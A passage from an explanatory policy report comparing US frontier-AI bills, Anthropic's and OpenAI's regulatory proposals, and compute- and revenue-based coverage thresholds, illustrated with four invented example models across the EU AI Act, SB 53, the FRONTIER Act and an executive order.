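Anthropic's main defence in June was that other AI models could find the same software flaws. It is also unclear whether this defence would have worked under the bill. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic because anyone could download some of those models. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a court might decide that a dangerous answer is still a risk even if several chatbots give it.

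The bill would make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent a repeat of the June letter on those grounds. Officials might still try to use export controls by citing another danger to national security.

An order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, which addresses distillation. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An unconnected company that had already copied the model's abilities could keep using its own model, and if that model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the secretary couldn't issue an emergency order against it.

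### Prospects in Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). By then Democrats had won control of both chambers, starting in January.

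*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Trahan published an outline on 19 November, but a week later there was still no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast. None of the reported changes would let officials lower the thresholds.

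The July version of the bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill sets no delayed start date for the override, but it would give large developers at least a year to publish a framework. Licensed assessments would begin later still, up to a year after the first suitable evaluator got its licence. Developers could therefore have fewer duties in the first year than they have now, unless courts decided that the existing state duties weren't, in the bill's words, "new substantive obligations".

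If Trahan's bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will expire and she would have to introduce it again. President Trump would also have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted measures that might slow the industry.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

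In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act's and a different financial test. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. It would therefore cover the laboratory that spends $4 billion over three years but earns little, and a research company with no sales if its yearly spending was high enough.

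Anthropic's framework would place no duties on a company too small to meet its financial test, however large the company's model. The FRONTIER Act would at least require such a company to publish a report and disclose incidents. Anthropic's framework covers more of the big companies' models than the Act does, because its compute threshold is lower, but its financial test leaves out more small companies. Exempting small companies is easy to defend if they can't yet afford to train dangerous models, but it gets harder to defend as training becomes cheaper.

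Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less compute over time and suggests a capability threshold could then make sense. Under its framework, a government agency would review the coverage rules at least once a year, twice as often as the FRONTIER Act requires, and the review wouldn't be limited to raising the thresholds. The framework doesn't specify what the capability threshold would measure, so a legislature would still have to decide that.

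Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. Under the company's framework, a government agency trying to stop a dangerous model might fine the developer, block it from releasing more models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to limit this power, such as requiring a court order or letting the agency act only on specified violations.

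Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill, which leaked in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

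The amount of harm is nearly the same in Anthropic's draft as in the FRONTIER Act, but the department must convince a judge before it stops a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop the model first and justify the decision later. Anthropic's rule would have made the June shutdown much harder, and the company has an obvious interest in it. The rule is also a reasonable protection against political favouritism if the court can act within hours. If the court takes weeks, an open model could spread beyond anyone's control before the judge rules.

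### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) relies more on capability. Once the government had enough expertise, the "most capable" models would have to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before public release. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would also need periodic assessments by certified outsiders. Further thresholds would determine when a new version of a model needed another evaluation.

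CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants the requirement to apply only to the most capable systems and to leave room for companies to make small improvements to their products.

Khan (2026) criticizes the proposal in a paper of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She objects that the thresholds are undefined. Until lawmakers set them and decide who pays for the tests, she argues, nobody can tell whether the plan protects start-ups or shields the leading companies from competition. She compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the top tier. The proposal also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several duties depend on the term. Such definitions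 can take years to settle, as with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, for which the government still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident four years later.

Khan's criticism of the deadline is especially persuasive. If CAISI can finish three evaluations a month and developers submit five models in one month, two could go on sale without a completed evaluation, just when the evaluators are busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which would delay those two models but still get them tested. OpenAI's rule protects companies from an agency that delays a release indefinitely, and an extension with a firm end date would keep most of that protection.

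She also points out that open-weight models don't fit the plan's incident reports, since a developer can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. And because there are only about five leading American developers, the government could perhaps test their models itself instead of building a new industry of certified assessors. That would keep the tests closer to classified information and avoid having companies pay their own assessors. But it would need more staff than CAISI is likely to have soon, because experts can earn much more in industry.

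OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want federal rules on frontier safety to replace state ones. Khan warns that Congress could abolish working state laws years before CAISI has reliable ways to measure self-improvement or loss of control. Anthropic would accept federal preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own framework.

### Thresholds that follow the largest models

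OpenAI's phrase "most capable" implies a relative threshold, one that depends on the best or largest models of the day. The simplest version uses compute. If C_max is the compute of the largest known training run and k is a fraction that the law sets, the threshold is

T = k × C_max

If k is one tenth and the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^26 after one year and 1.25 × 10^27 after two. The number of covered models stays fairly small without a vote or new regulation to raise the threshold, and a company well behind the leaders knows it will probably stay out of scope.

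An ability can leave the scope of such a rule surprisingly fast. Let C₀ be the compute that the ability needs at first, T₀ the threshold at that time, g the yearly growth of the largest runs and r the yearly fall in the compute needed. A new model with the ability can escape after t years, where

t = ln(C₀ / T₀) / ln(g × r)

Suppose the ability needs 10^26 FLOP at first, twice the threshold of 5 × 10^25. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer could reach the ability below a fixed threshold after about eight months. If the threshold also rises fivefold each year, this takes about three months.

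One company can also change a relative threshold. If a single developer trained a model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would triple to 1.5 × 10^26, and the rule would stop covering every model between the old and new thresholds, even though those models would be no safer. Basing the rule on the fifth-largest run would reduce this effect. A regulator would still need confidential figures from developers, since outside estimates for a single model can differ severalfold. It would also have to publish the threshold in advance so that companies could plan.

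One part of Anthropic's framework compares a developer's new models with its own earlier ones, so it doesn't need rivals' figures. A covered company would have to publish a safety report when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the four risk areas, or a similarly capable model with materially weaker safeguards. As with Amodei's waiting period, a company could try to avoid the rule by dividing a large improvement into several small ones.

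### Four invented models

The differences between the rules are easiest to see with example models. The examples assume that each developer offers its model in both Europe and California and that the compute figures are exact. The giant company exceeds every financial threshold. The biology model designs proteins and can't hold a conversation.

| Model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Executive Order 14409 |
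|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless model from a giant company, 3 × 10^26 | Upper tier, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | Covered, with the extra duties for large developers | Covered in the top tier; no grounds for an emergency order | Not covered if it is poor at hacking |
| Open model with strong hacking skills, 8 × 10^24 | Lower tier; **uncertain** whether the Commission would move it up | Not covered | Not covered | **Uncertain**: its skills may qualify, but the framework reportedly leaves out open models |
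| Model from a company with $40 million in revenue, 2 × 10^26 | Upper tier, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | Covered, without the extra duties | Covered; **uncertain** whether in the lowest or middle tier | **Uncertain**: depends on its hacking skills and a secret threshold |
| Specialised biology model, 10^23 | Probably not covered as a general-purpose model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

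The giant's harmless model is a clear false positive under three of the four rules. The added burden is modest, because a company of that size needs a safety framework and an evaluator anyway, and one more model adds mainly a report and some tests. In Europe, the company could try to show that the model is well behind the leading ones. The executive order correctly excludes the model, if the secret benchmark works, because it is based directly on ability.

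The open hacking model is a more serious problem. Under the EU's Act, the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice it, and the developer might already have published the parameters. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it, because its compute is less than a twelfth of their thresholds. Raising the federal threshold would make no difference, and the under secretary would have no power to lower it. The executive order's benchmark could identify the model's skills, but the decision to exclude open-weight models would probably prevent officials from using the result. Anthropic's framework would not cover the model either, though it falls only 2 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold.

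If the company's $40 million in revenue is its total for 36 months, it falls below the FRONTIER Act's $50 million test and stays in the lowest tier. If the company earns $40 million a year, it passes that test after 15 months, but it would still need $1 billion in AI spending to reach the middle tier. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for this model cost only about $140 million, so a company with one such model would probably stay in the lowest tier. A company that had also paid for several large experiments, a big staff and earlier models might reach the middle tier.

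The EU's AI Act would treat this small company's model much like the large company's, because its upper tier has no revenue test. That is a heavy burden for a company with so little income, but investors who can pay for the training run can presumably also pay for some safety testing. The FRONTIER Act would cost the company much less, but officials might learn that the model was dangerous only from the company's own report or an incident. They could then issue an emergency order.

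None of the four rules covers the biology model, mainly because three of them apply to general-purpose models and the executive order concerns only hacking. Its compute is also a thousandth of the American threshold. President Biden's revoked order had a separate threshold for biological models, also 10^23, which would have applied to a slightly larger version. That threshold would have covered many harmless research tools too, so it made sense only with light duties, such as a report. None of the four rules has replaced it, although help with biological weapons is one of the main dangers that the FRONTIER Act and the state laws are meant to address.
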